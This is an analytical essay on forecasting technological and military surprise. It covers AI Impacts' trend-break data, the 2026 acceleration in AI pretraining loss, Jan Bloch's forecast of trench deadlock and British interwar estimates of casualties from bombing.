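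The first check would have divided the evidence on Iraq roughly as follows.

| Status in October 2002 | Evidence or belief |
|---|---|
| Known | Iraq had used chemical weapons, hidden a nuclear programme before 1991 and failed to account for all its declared stocks. It was buying aluminium tubes. |
| Unclear | What had happened to the missing stocks, what the tubes were for and whether Curveball was reliable. |
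| Presumed | Iraq had continued its weapons programmes, and its secrecy showed that it was hiding them. |

For the second check, the obvious comparison was with Iraq in 1990. Iraq still had the same ruler, skilled technicians and a habit of deceiving outsiders, but it had since been through years of inspections and sanctions. Sanctions gave Saddam a reason to disarm and made him hide legitimate purchases, so secrecy was weaker evidence of a weapons programme than it had been in 1990.

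A history of the issue would have shown that the agencies grew more confident while much of their information became outdated. A review published by the CIA found that the analysis relied heavily on information from before inspections ended in late 1998. The third check would also have led the agencies to ask what Saddam had wanted since 1991. Regional experts might not have guessed the answer, since the Commission found that their assumptions did not allow for the possibility that he had destroyed his stocks.

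The checks would probably have lowered the agencies' confidence without producing the right answer. They also help only if people use them. The Iraq Inquiry, a British investigation, cites a Senate report which found that the American agencies already had formal ways to challenge their assumptions but did not use them. Bundy's memorandum on France shows that an official can also list differences at length and still choose the ones that support a decision.

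Neustadt and May supported their checks with case histories and their experience teaching officials, not with a controlled test of forecasts. Green and Armstrong's structured analogies procedure includes listing similarities and differences, but they did not test that step separately in their experiment. In 2018 the psychologist David Mandel and colleagues tested a related method, in which intelligence analysts compare each piece of evidence with several competing hypotheses. Analysts trained in the method were slightly less accurate on a probability task than colleagues who used no set procedure. Averaging several analysts' estimates improved accuracy substantially.

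## Long data series and how often technology jumps

Officials who reason from one or two precedents cannot tell how unusual those cases were. With long series of measurements, a forecaster can count how often a technology suddenly moved far ahead of its earlier trend. The research group AI Impacts did this for 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages, to learn whether AI was likely to advance in jumps. Its results also give a rough base rate for other technologies.

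### Measuring a trend break

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, measures a trend break by how many years early the progress arrived. Let $x_1$ be the last record, set in year $t_1$, and $x_2$ the new one, set in year $t_2$. If the earlier trend rose by $r$ a year, then

$$\text{lead in years} = \frac{x_2 - x_1}{r} - (t_2 - t_1)$$

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago, progress had been two units a year, and a new device now reaches 800. The device delivers 100 years of progress in five years, so its lead is 95 years, short of the 100 needed to count as large. The researchers also called a break "robust" if, judging by eye, they found the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to fall plainly outside it.

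AI Impacts (2019) chose its cases even less formally. It collected about ninety suggestions, many from questions on Facebook and Quora and from a bounty for good examples. The researchers also searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt jumps. Because they were looking for jumps, the trends they studied probably contain more of them than technology in general does.

Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one lead of ten years or more, and 12 had a large, robust break. Ten events caused all the large, robust breaks.

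| Year | Event | Measure | Lead in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| c. 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | about 400 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 |
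| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of span | over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | A ceramic superconductor | Highest working temperature | 140 |

### The military breaks

Three of the ten events were new weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Nothing in the record of chemical explosives suggested this jump, although physicists who studied fission foresaw it.

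In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. Until then the fastest way to deliver a weapon across the Atlantic was by aircraft. The R-7 travelled at about 10,000 knots and cut the time between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Two months later a version of the same rocket put Sputnik into orbit.

The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away in 1918, sent its shells 25 miles up. Its payload was small, its barrel wore out quickly and it could hit nothing smaller than a city. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time, but that nobody had thought it worth building until Germany wanted to frighten Parisians. If so, the jump reflects a change in military demand more than in engineering ability. The gun did not alter the course of the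 war, so being two centuries ahead of the previous trend does not guarantee that a weapon matters.

### From a count to a probability

On average, each trend had 0.001 large, robust breaks a year. Suppose that a government watches 50 independent trends for 20 years. It should expect one such break, and the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{50 \times 20} \approx 0.63$$

This estimate is probably too high, because AI Impacts picked trends that looked abrupt and treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound. Real trends are also not independent. For example, the flight of 1919 broke the records for moving both passengers and weapons across the Atlantic. If the 50 trends formed ten groups of five that always jumped together, the chance would fall to 18 percent.

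The averaging method matters just as much. The figure of 0.001 averages the separate rates for each trend, so a short trend counts as much as a long one. When AI Impacts instead pooled all the years of all the trends, it got about 0.0002 a year, which also gives 18 percent. But the pooled figure includes thousands of years of poor data on ancient buildings. Most of the breaks came after 1800, and a forecaster today would rather know the modern rate.

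Nuño Sempere, who had earlier investigated ship sizes for the project, made a separate estimate that avoids selecting for jumps. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, read briefly about each, and judged that 12 of them (24 percent) had big discontinuities. He guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which left four technologies, or 8 percent, rounded to 10. Among technologies that did jump, the first jump came on average 88 years after the technology began or after 1750, whichever was later, which is a rate of about 1 percent a year. Multiplying this by the 10 percent of technologies that jump gives an overall rate of about 0.1 percent a year for each technology.

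The agreement with AI Impacts depends on the guess that a third of Sempere's 12 big discontinuities count as breaks. AI Impacts studied eight of the same technologies and found large, robust breaks in three, which makes the guess reasonable, though eight cases are very few. If all 12 counted, the rate would be 0.0024 a year, and the chance of at least one break in 50 trends over 20 years would be 91 percent. The historical record is therefore compatible with a chance anywhere from about 18 to 91 percent, depending on what counts as a break and how a forecaster averages.

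These are also rates of trend breaks, not of technological security shocks. The 1987 superconductor was a break, but it forced no government to change its defence plans. Shocks can also occur without a break. When Commodore Perry's American warships, some of them steam-powered, reached Japan in 1853, Western navies had been using steam for decades. The ships still shocked the Japanese government, which had kept most foreigners out for two centuries. To estimate the rate of shocks, a government would have to multiply the rate of breaks by the share that matter to security, then add the rate of shocks that come from gradual progress. Of these three numbers, AI Impacts' data provide only the rate of breaks.

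### How the measure and the curve change the answer

Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in explosive power per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear sign that they were a cheaper way to produce an explosion, though the evidence on cost was weak. Both measures can matter to a planner, because power per kilogram determines whether one aircraft can destroy a city and cost limits how many cities a country can threaten.

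The telegraph of 1858 is a simpler example. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so it was far faster than a ship for a short message but slower for one of more than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts measured the speed of a 140-character message and found a lead of more than two thousand years, but it would have found no lead if it had used a long report as the test.

Jumps were most common in narrow features of products, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. The 16 trends of this kind had an average of 4.6 jumps each, including small and doubtful ones, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. Engineers can make one feature extreme by sacrificing others, as the makers of the Paris Gun did with accuracy, and this is easier than improving everything a user cares about at once. A forecaster who hears of a record-breaking weapon should therefore ask what its designers gave up.

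The size of a jump also depends on the curve a forecaster fits to the earlier data. Explosives improved about fourfold in the thousand years before 1945. If that growth was exponential, another 2,250-fold improvement would have taken about 5,600 years, which is of the same order as AI Impacts' figure. If it was linear, the same rough numbers imply three million years. Nuclear weapons are an enormous break from the trend either way, but it is less certain whether other cases are breaks.

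The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no full record of ship sizes, so it used the largest warships of the Royal Navy as a stand-in. With linear or exponential growth, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead. But the warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply and becomes infinite at a fixed date $T$:

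$$\text{size} = \frac{C}{T - t}$$

On this curve the lead drops to 11 or 13 years. The curve predicted ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s, so a ship of any size launched in 1858 could have been only about a decade early.

The hyperbola fitted the past better, but its forecast was absurd. According to Grace, it took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*, by many measures. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years and never filled its holds. A good fit to past data is not enough to choose a curve for a forecast, so a sensible forecaster would try several and report how much their forecasts differ.

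### Jumps that a forecaster could see coming

Some breaks occur because a technology must meet a separate requirement before it can count toward a record. An aircraft could not hold the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, for example, until it had the range to cross. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of a record ocean liner in 1909, but it could travel only a few hundred feet. Aircraft became faster every year, but this did not affect the record until 1919, when one first crossed without stopping. It was about four times as fast as the best liner, so 16 years of gradual improvement appeared in the record all at once.

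For the ballistic missile, physics even determined the minimum size of the jump. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts like a thrown stone, so it has to move fast to go far. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees at speed $v$ lands at a distance $R = v^2/g$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Its horizontal speed is $v/\sqrt{2}$, so it covers the distance at

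$$\text{crossing speed} = \sqrt{\frac{gR}{2}}$$

For the shortest Atlantic crossing, about 1,600 miles, this gives about 7,000 knots. In AI Impacts' data, the record set in 1945 was 288 knots, by the Lockheed Constellation, an airliner. Any ballistic missile that could cross the ocean would cause a large break unless aircraft first became about 24 times faster.

Someone who followed rockets as well as aircraft could have predicted the jump. The German V-2 of 1944 was already much faster than any aircraft but had a range of only about 200 miles. The forecaster would have needed to track rocket range, the remaining requirement, and could have ignored the record for crossing the Atlantic. This approach combines mechanistic evidence with a data series and is much more informative than the base rate of 0.001 a year.

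The method estimates the size of the jump more reliably than its date, because the date also depends on how much a government is willing to spend on range. The method is also easier to apply in hindsight. We remember rockets because they crossed their threshold, and Grace does not count the technologies that improved but never crossed one.

### Forecasts of military technology over 20 to 30 years

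Experts can combine trends with knowledge of what engineers are working on. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) checked how well this had worked for ground warfare. They took 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources written between 1991 and 2000, including a novel by an American intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each forecast from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true). A forecast counted as true if anyone in the world was selling the system, was using it, or had shown in tests that a finished version worked.

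The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information, such as sensors, cyberwarfare and command systems, averaged 0.87, while those about physical things, such as guns, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. An earlier study of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 found a similar gap, with about 80 percent correct for computers and communications and less than half for other fields. Its author, Richard Albright, suggested that steady trends in the price and power of computers had made the computer and communications forecasts more accurate.

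Part of the gap in the military forecasts arises because some statements in the lowest-scoring group nearly contradict each other. That group, weapons that fire at visible targets, contained nine statements and averaged 0.50. Two were forecasts that laser weapons and electromagnetic guns would not be available on ground or air platforms, and two were forecasts that aircraft would carry them. The scores of such opposing forecasts will average about 0.5 whatever happens.

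The scoring was also generous. Kott and Perconti removed qualifications such as "if sufficient progress is made", left out forecasts too vague to assess and asked only whether a technology existed by the deadline. Another study they cite counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened near the predicted year, and just 14 percent of its forecasts looking more than ten years ahead met that standard. Kott and Perconti did not compare the experts' forecasts with a simple rule, such as predicting that everything under development in the 1990s would work by 2020. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much skill a score of 0.76 represents.

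For a government worried about surprise, the study's biggest gap is that it did not count important technologies that nobody forecast. Kott and Perconti acknowledge this and call such misses just as serious as false predictions. A score of 0.76 on 81 forecasts is equivalent to about 62 correct ones. With that same score, the forecasters would have foreseen about 76 percent of the important technologies that appeared by 2020 if they missed 20 others, but about 38 percent if they missed 100.

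### Eight centuries of small arms

Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, looked for a trend long enough to support a forecast to 2050. They collected data on more than 120 infantry weapons, from medieval longbows to modern assault rifles. No single property improved steadily. Early guns, for example, fired more slowly than bows. They therefore combined muzzle velocity $V$, effective range $D$, projectile mass $M$ and rate of fire $R$ into one measure:

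$$F = 1.1 \times 10^{-6}\, V^{2.0} D^{2.35} M^{0.61} R^{0.39}$$

They fitted the exponents and the curve over time together. In the version they preferred, growth itself sped up over the centuries:

$$\log_{10} F = 1.0 + 8.27 \times 10^{-6} (\text{year} - 1200)^2$$

Extending the trend to 2050 gives a logarithm of 6.97, compared with 6.18 for the best existing weapon, so the measure would rise about sixfold. The paper then checks whether known research could produce such an increase. A 10 percent gain in velocity, a 70 percent gain in range from computerised aiming and an 80 percent heavier bullet would together add 0.78 to the logarithm, close to the 0.80 expected from the trend.

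A smooth trend is easier to find when researchers can choose how to weight the components of their measure. Kott and colleagues guarded against this by fitting the measure to weapons from before 1800 or 1900 and testing it on later ones, with an average error of about 11 percent. This is good evidence that the trend is more than an accident of fitting. But the data do not settle its shape, because all five curves they tried explained between 94 and 96 percent of the variation. The best fit was a curve with a sudden change of pace in 1832, but they chose the smooth one because it was simpler and did better on later weapons. The same 800 years can therefore be read as steady acceleration or as two periods separated by a sudden change of pace.

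The trend also omits many machine guns, because Kott and colleagues left out weapons that needed a second soldier to carry the ammunition. An army in 1900 could have forecast the infantry rifle very well and still been unprepared for what machine guns would do to its riflemen.

### How long a quiet period has to last

A further difficulty with counts of wars is that the underlying rate may have changed. Many people conclude that large wars between states have become less likely because relatively few have occurred since 1945. In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested this with data on 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003. He simulated many alternative histories in which the underlying risk never changed, and quiet periods like the one since 1945 were not unusual in them. He calculated that the relative peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be statistically significant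 evidence of a change.

A simpler calculation shows why it takes so long. If world wars start at a constant rate of two per century, the chance of none in 80 years is $0.98^{80}$, or about 20 percent, so the absence of one since 1945 is not very surprising. The chance falls below 5 percent only after about 150 years. Clauset's models, which use wars of many sizes, require somewhat longer.

Nuclear deterrence or trade may well have reduced the risk despite his result, but we cannot yet tell from the count alone, so the case for that has to rest on evidence about how they work. Counts of trend breaks in technology have the same limitation. A government watching 50 trends for 20 years would expect two breaks if the rate had doubled and one if it had not. Seeing two would multiply the odds of a doubled rate by only about 1.5.

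### AI before and after 2020

A change of pace is easier to detect in something researchers measure often. AI Impacts had two such trends for AI, and both were smooth. Between 1984 and 2018, the rating of the best chess program was never ten years ahead of its trend. AlexNet, a neural network that labelled images unusually well in 2012, was a few years ahead, but the trend before it was only two years long. Two trends are weak evidence about AI as a whole, and one of the main measures of progress has since changed pace sharply.

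That measure is pretraining loss. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. Developers then test it on text it has not seen. If it gives the token that actually comes next a probability $p_i$, its loss over $N$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported how well the company's models predicted its own computer code, measured by loss, where lower is better. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.76 for a model that has since produced major results in mathematics. This means that the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct token rose from about 37 to 47 percent.

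Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

By AI Impacts' standard, this is a change in the growth rate and not yet a trend break. Nine months at the new pace produced about five years of progress at the old one, so the lead is less than five years. This measure could never show a large break, because loss cannot fall below zero. Starting from a loss of 0.90, even perfect prediction would be only 41 years ahead of the old trend. A change in the growth rate can still be a warning. Grace noticed sharp changes in the growth rate of 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a break.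 She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

A forecast depends on why the pace changed. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to AI automating the work, although AI has contributed to the design of its latest models. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong forum commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that the delayed progress then arrived all at once. The older data fit this explanation. The loss was about 0.91 for GPT-4 in early 2023, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives 0.902 for o3, which OpenAI released two years later.

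The explanations lead to different forecasts. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by roughly 0.06 a year on average. The pace may return to about that rate if 2026 was mostly a year of catching up, but even 0.156 a year may be too low if AI is increasingly speeding up its own development. One year of data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Unlike Clauset's case, which needs a century of data, another year or two of measurements should help a great deal.

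Part of the acceleration could also come from the measurement. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change after GPT-4 in how it divides text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so the change would have hidden some of the earlier progress, making the old trend look too slow and the acceleration too large.

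Loss also leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, raised this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when he published the company's loss curve in December. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A forecaster who watched only the loss would have thought OpenAI's models hardly improved between 2023 and 2025.

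Measures of what models can do changed pace at other times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration in three of four measures, around the time when models began to reason step by step. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts at unusual programming tasks, followed a straight line throughout. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, found that OpenAI's progress on a capability index roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's change to AI helping with research, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. If so, each company sped up once, and a forecaster should not expect the speed to double every year.

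The mathematical results may be another case of gradual progress crossing a threshold. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and the breakthroughs began when it switched to the model with a loss of about 0.76. As thezvi points out, many things improved at the same time, so the lower loss may not have caused the breakthroughs. Anyone could have calculated the missile's jump in advance from the formula connecting range to speed, but nobody has a formula that connects loss to mathematical ability.

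OpenAI expects further major capabilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, a model would reach 0.69 in about five months at the 2026 pace, or in a little over a year at the average pace since GPT-3.5. OpenAI does not know what those capabilities will be and says it may not be testing for them.

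## Two forecasts drawn from earlier wars: trench deadlock and city bombing

Forecasters can also combine measurements of a new weapon with the record of past wars. Jan Bloch, a Warsaw banker and railway financier, did this in a six-volume study in 1898, predicting that the next great European war would be a long deadlock between entrenched armies. Between the world wars, British officials used the air raids of 1917 and 1918 to predict deaths from bombing, and their figure was about ten times too high. Bloch explained how the new rifles and guns would stop an attack, while the officials relied on little more than a ratio of casualties to bombs.

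### Bloch's forecast

Bloch, in *Is War Now Impossible?* (1899), the English abridgement of his study, explained his reasoning to the journalist W. T. Stead. An ordinary soldier could fire twelve times as many shots a minute as in 1870. Smaller bullets let him carry 170 cartridges, up from the 84 that Russian soldiers had carried in 1877. The new bullets flew almost flat, so they could hit anyone along a mile or more of their path, and with smokeless powder, firing no longer gave away the marksman's position. A shell burst into 240 pieces, whereas older shells had burst into 30 at most.

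Bloch reported a calculation that 100 men in a trench could hit 336 out of 400 attackers crossing the last 300 yards. A simple formula shows why the rate of fire matters so much. If $n$ defenders each fire $r$ shots a minute, a fraction $p$ of the shots hit, and the attackers cross a distance $d$ at speed $v$, then

$$\text{hits} = \frac{n\,r\,p\,d}{v}$$

If the attackers advance 100 yards a minute and each defender fires 12 shots a minute, the defenders fire 3,600 shots in all, and about 9 percent must hit to reach Bloch's figure. With the same accuracy at three shots a minute, they would hit 84 attackers, and the other 316 would reach the trench.

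Bloch also drew on past cases such as Plevna, in Bulgaria, where Turkish troops behind improvised earthworks held up a Russian army for months in 1877. He expected every invader in Europe to face whole networks of such defenses. Armies would attack at first, suffer terrible losses, and then dig in. The outcome would depend on how long each country could feed its people and supply its troops.

Bloch doubted that any country could do so for long. A war between the two European alliances would put ten million men in the field. At eight shillings a day each, they would cost £4 million a day, or £1,460 million a year, more than all the wars in Europe from Waterloo to 1878 had cost. Germany's own wheat would feed the country for only about 263 days a year. Bloch expected hunger to lead to revolution, and concluded that a great war had become "impossible". He meant that no state could win one without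 ruining itself. The Spectator called this use of the word "somewhat special" in 1899.

### What Bloch got right and wrong

By the end of 1914 trenches ran from Switzerland to the North Sea, and the war lasted more than four years. During the war H. G. Wells wrote in *What is Coming?* that Bloch had emerged from it with the most honour of any prophet. I. F. Clarke, a historian of writing about future wars, says that after four decades of such books, only Bloch warned of a war of entrenchments. Bloch predicted several connected things, including the early slaughter, the trenches, the stalemate and the food shortages, and gave a reason for each. This makes luck a less likely explanation for his success, although with so many predictions in print, one could have been right by luck.

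He was also less alone than Clarke suggests. History Today's *The Man Who Predicted the Great War* mentions Émile Mayer, a French captain who asked in 1890 whether stronger artillery would give the defence the advantage.

Bloch was wrong about how far finances would limit war. Stead reminded him that bankrupt states had often fought wars, and that in 1876 Lord Derby had wrongly expected Russia's poor finances to keep it from fighting Turkey. Bloch replied that such precedents did not apply to modern societies, which depended on credit. His theory was untested, because no modern credit economy had yet been through a great war. From 1914 governments taxed, borrowed and printed money to fight for four years, so the old precedents were a better guide.

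Bloch told Stead that Russia could bear a war better than its neighbours because it exported grain. But the Russian monarchy was the first to fall, in 1917, after bread ran short in the capital. The country still grew a great deal of food but could not get enough of it to the cities. Bloch had warned of this danger in general terms, and according to Sapper's *Overcoming War* (2008), Bloch's full study did predict revolution in Russia.

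His account of the battlefield was incomplete too. He didn't foresee indirect fire, in which crews of heavy guns hit targets they cannot see, and artillery caused more casualties than the rifles he had stressed. Later in the war, bombardments often kept defenders under cover long enough for infantry to capture the first trenches. The attackers then had to advance on foot across broken ground while the defenders brought up reserves by rail. This helped prolong the deadlock, and calculations based on rifle fire don't account for it.

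### Why many officers drew the opposite lesson

In June 1901 Bloch presented his argument to British officers at the Royal United Service Institution in London. He used the Boer War, which was still going on in South Africa, as evidence. Four months of Boer shelling had caused only about 250 casualties among the entrenched British at Ladysmith. At Spion Kop, where the rocky ground prevented the British from digging proper trenches, they lost about 1,500 men.

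Some of the officers' objections were reasonable. Colonel Downing of the Royal Artillery said that guns could support an attack by keeping down the defenders' fire, even without hitting many of them. This would lower $r$ in the formula. If shelling cuts the defenders' rate from 12 shots a minute to three, the attackers do as well as they would have against slower rifles. A few battles in South Africa could not settle whether guns could do this against deep trenches, which was a question of engineering and tactics.

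Many officers also thought South Africa too unusual to teach much about Europe. Bloch agreed that the two differed, but argued that the difference supported his case, because mounted troops could ride around a defended position in South Africa, while continuous fortifications in Europe would leave no way round. Admiral Fremantle correctly doubted that any of this would prevent war, because heavy casualties never had.

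The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 seemed to refute Bloch. Japanese infantry repeatedly attacked entrenched Russians head-on, and Japan won. Captain Nash wrote in an artillery journal in 1906 that the offensive had "always succeeded" in the war. Roads to the Great War (2020), a history blog, explains that Europeans credited the victories to the attackers' discipline and spirit, and thought they confirmed beliefs that the Boer War had shaken. According to the historian Jonathan Bailey, many critics said Bloch had ignored the human spirit. But the military writer Basil Liddell Hart later used the same war as evidence for Bloch, because it had machine guns, barbed wire and trenches.

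Both sides could cite the war because they were asking different questions. Officers wanted to know whether determined infantry could take a trench, and the Japanese had shown that they could, with terrible losses. Bloch asked whether a great power could win a long war without exhausting itself. By 1905 Japan was running short of men and money, and Russia made peace in the middle of a revolution, which fits his argument fairly well. Russian commanders had also retreated from positions they might have held, so the Japanese successes were weak evidence about attacks on a more stubborn enemy.

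In *The Experts in War*, Bloch blamed his reception on military training, which he believed discouraged original thought. Many scholars, including Van Evera (1984), have since written of a "cult of the offensive" before 1914. But HistoryNet points out that every great power sent observers to the Russo-Japanese War, and that staff officers studied their reports closely and knew about the losses. *The 'Cult of the Offensive' Revisited* (2002) argues that the emphasis on spirit had a sound military basis. In this view, officers believed that soldiers needed more courage to fight with modern weapons, not that courage could replace firepower. In *The influence of the Boer War (1899-1902) on the tactical development*, Jones (2009) finds that the British Army changed its infantry, artillery and cavalry tactics because of what it had learned in South Africa.

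So the officers did learn from these wars, but mostly about how to attack under fire. They concentrated on this because their governments had aims that only an attack could achieve, which left them little use for a forecast that attacks would fail. Germany's plan for fighting France and Russia required a quick victory over France, and France could not recover its lost provinces by staying on the defensive.

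### Fifty casualties per ton

In the early 1920s the staff of the Royal Air Force (RAF) adopted a formula for air raids on cities. It assumed that each ton of bombs would kill 17 people and wound 33, according to *Inflated by Air* (Corum, 1998). In *The Expected Attack*, the opening chapter of his 1950 official history of Britain's wartime social policy, Richard Titmuss traced these figures to 16 German night raids on London in 1917 and 1918. By his account, the Air Staff estimated that 21 tons of bombs had caused 1,088 casualties in these raids, or 52 per ton, and rounded this to 50.

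The data were poor. In *The Expected Consequences*, the next chapter, Titmuss notes that a later official history put the total weight of the bombs at about 24.5 tons. Shells from Britain's own anti-aircraft guns had caused 130 of the casualties, and a rush to a shelter had caused another 28. Using the higher tonnage and excluding those 158 people gives a rate of 38 casualties per ton. Two raids accounted for more than 40 percent of the casualties, so a few unlucky hits strongly affected the average.

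Meanwhile, estimates of the tonnage of bombs rose. In 1922 Lord Balfour warned that an enemy could drop 75 tons a day on London. By 1937 the Air Staff expected 644 tons a day, and thought Germany might try to drop as much as 3,500 tons in the first 24 hours. In 1938 the Home Office adopted a higher casualty rate, based on raids on Barcelona that March during the Spanish Civil War, in which 42 tons had reportedly killed 1,000 people and injured 2,000. Officials arbitrarily assumed that half of the injuries were serious, and used a rate of 72 casualties per ton: 24 dead, 24 seriously injured and 24 slightly injured.

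The history blog Airminded's *The expected holocaust* (2008) combines these figures into a forecast for the first day of war. Counting only the dead and seriously injured gives 48 casualties per ton, so

$$3{,}500 \times 48 = 168{,}000$$

Half of these people would have died. If the Germans had then dropped 700 tons a day until the 60th day, total casualties would have reached about 2.15 million, although Airminded warns that they might not have kept up that pace. In 1937 an official committee assumed 600,000 killed and 1.2 million injured in 60 days. At 50 casualties per ton, that implies 36,000 tons, or 600 tons a day.

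Air attacks killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war, a tenth of the number the committee had expected in two months. Another 86,000 suffered serious injuries and 149,000 slight ones. The historian Richard Overy estimates that bombing killed around 600,000 civilians in all of Europe, about as many as the committee had predicted for Britain alone.

The forecast was too high mainly because it overestimated how many casualties each ton of bombs would cause. In London and other large cities, a ton caused between 15 and 20 casualties in 1940–41. In *Arithmetic of Stress*, a later chapter, Titmuss estimates that about 71,000 metric tons fell on the United Kingdom during the war, roughly twice the 36,000 that the 1937 figures imply. But London received far less than officials had feared, and the attacks lasted for years, which gave people time to take precautions.

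### Other rates the planners could have used

Rates from the First World War alone differed by a factor of more than 50. The table shows the totals from applying six rates to the first-day estimate of 3,500 tons. These totals include slight injuries, unlike the figure of 168,000.

| Source of the rate | Casualties per ton | Casualties from 3,500 tons |
|---|---|---|
| Day raids on London, 1917 | 121 | 424,000 |
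| Barcelona, March 1938 | 72 | 252,000 |
| Night raids on London, 1917–18 | 52 | 182,000 |
| Barcelona, almost the whole civil war | 17.2 | 60,000 |
| All German raids on Britain, 1914–18 | 16 | 56,000 |
| British raids on Germany, 1918 | 2.17 | 7,600 |

The last row uses Corum's figures for the RAF's bombing of German cities, in which 543 tons of bombs killed 797 people and wounded 380. The number of wounded looks too low, because German raids on Britain wounded more than twice as many people as they killed. At the British ratio, the RAF's bombing would have caused about 5 casualties per ton. The number of deaths is probably more reliable, and it comes to about 1.5 deaths per ton, compared with the 17 that the RAF assumed for London.

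Choosing among these rates was a reference class problem, and the planners had a reasonable argument for their choice. They had to protect London, which was far more crowded than most places that either side had bombed. A national average would have included bombs that fell on fields and small towns. But the planners had little evidence about London. *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015) records that 20 aircraft killed 162 people and injured 432 in the worst raid, on 13 June 1917. One such day could easily distort an average based on so few raids.

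The RAF also had an interest in a high figure. It had become a separate service only in 1918, the army and navy wanted to take back its aircraft, and a bomber that could win a war by itself was a strong argument for independence. But the Air Staff did not simply pick the most alarming number. In 1924 it assumed that three-quarters of the bombs would fall by day. Its own day and night figures would then have given

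$$0.75 \times 121 + 0.25 \times 52 \approx 104$$

casualties per ton, twice the rate it used. Institutional interest may explain why nobody in the RAF looked harder for reasons to lower the rate, but it does not explain the choice of 50.

The Ministry of Health could not dispute the Air Staff's figures, and by 1937 most senior civil officials did not know where the multiplier came from. In mid-1939 the Home Office received figures for almost the entire civil war in Barcelona, where 730 tons of bombs had caused 17.2 casualties per ton. Without the March 1938 raids, the rate was about 14. Barcelona was a large, crowded city, so these figures were much better evidence than 16 raids on London, and they came close to what happened in 1940. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether the officials who needed the new figures ever saw them.

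### Theorists, novels and Guernica

Many writers made similar predictions. In 1921 the Italian general Giulio Douhet argued in *The Command of the Air* that bombers would win future wars by devastating cities. He thought ten tons of bombs would destroy everything in a circle 500 metres across. In the raids on London in 1940, ten tons wrecked about 100 houses beyond repair. Corum describes several stories that made such ideas popular. In one of them, *Air War 1936* (1932), the former German airman Robert Knauss had Britain defeat France in a week by bombing Paris.

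Fiction made the RAF's multiplier easier to believe but did not produce it, since the RAF had the number before most of these books appeared. As Corum points out, the public had good reason to trust the writers, because many were experienced officers. But most of them drew on the same few raids and on each other's theories, so their agreement provided little more evidence than one writer's opinion would have.

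On 26 April 1937, German aircraft supporting the Nationalists in the Spanish Civil War bombed the Basque town of Guernica. The Basque government reported 1,654 dead and 889 wounded. Corum estimates that the Germans dropped 40 to 50 tons, so the reported figures work out to 51 to 64 casualties per ton. This seemed to confirm the multiplier almost exactly. But the Basque government had a strong motive to exaggerate, and newspapers that already expected bombers to destroy whole cities repeated its figures without checking them. Most later estimates put the death toll at no more than a few hundred.

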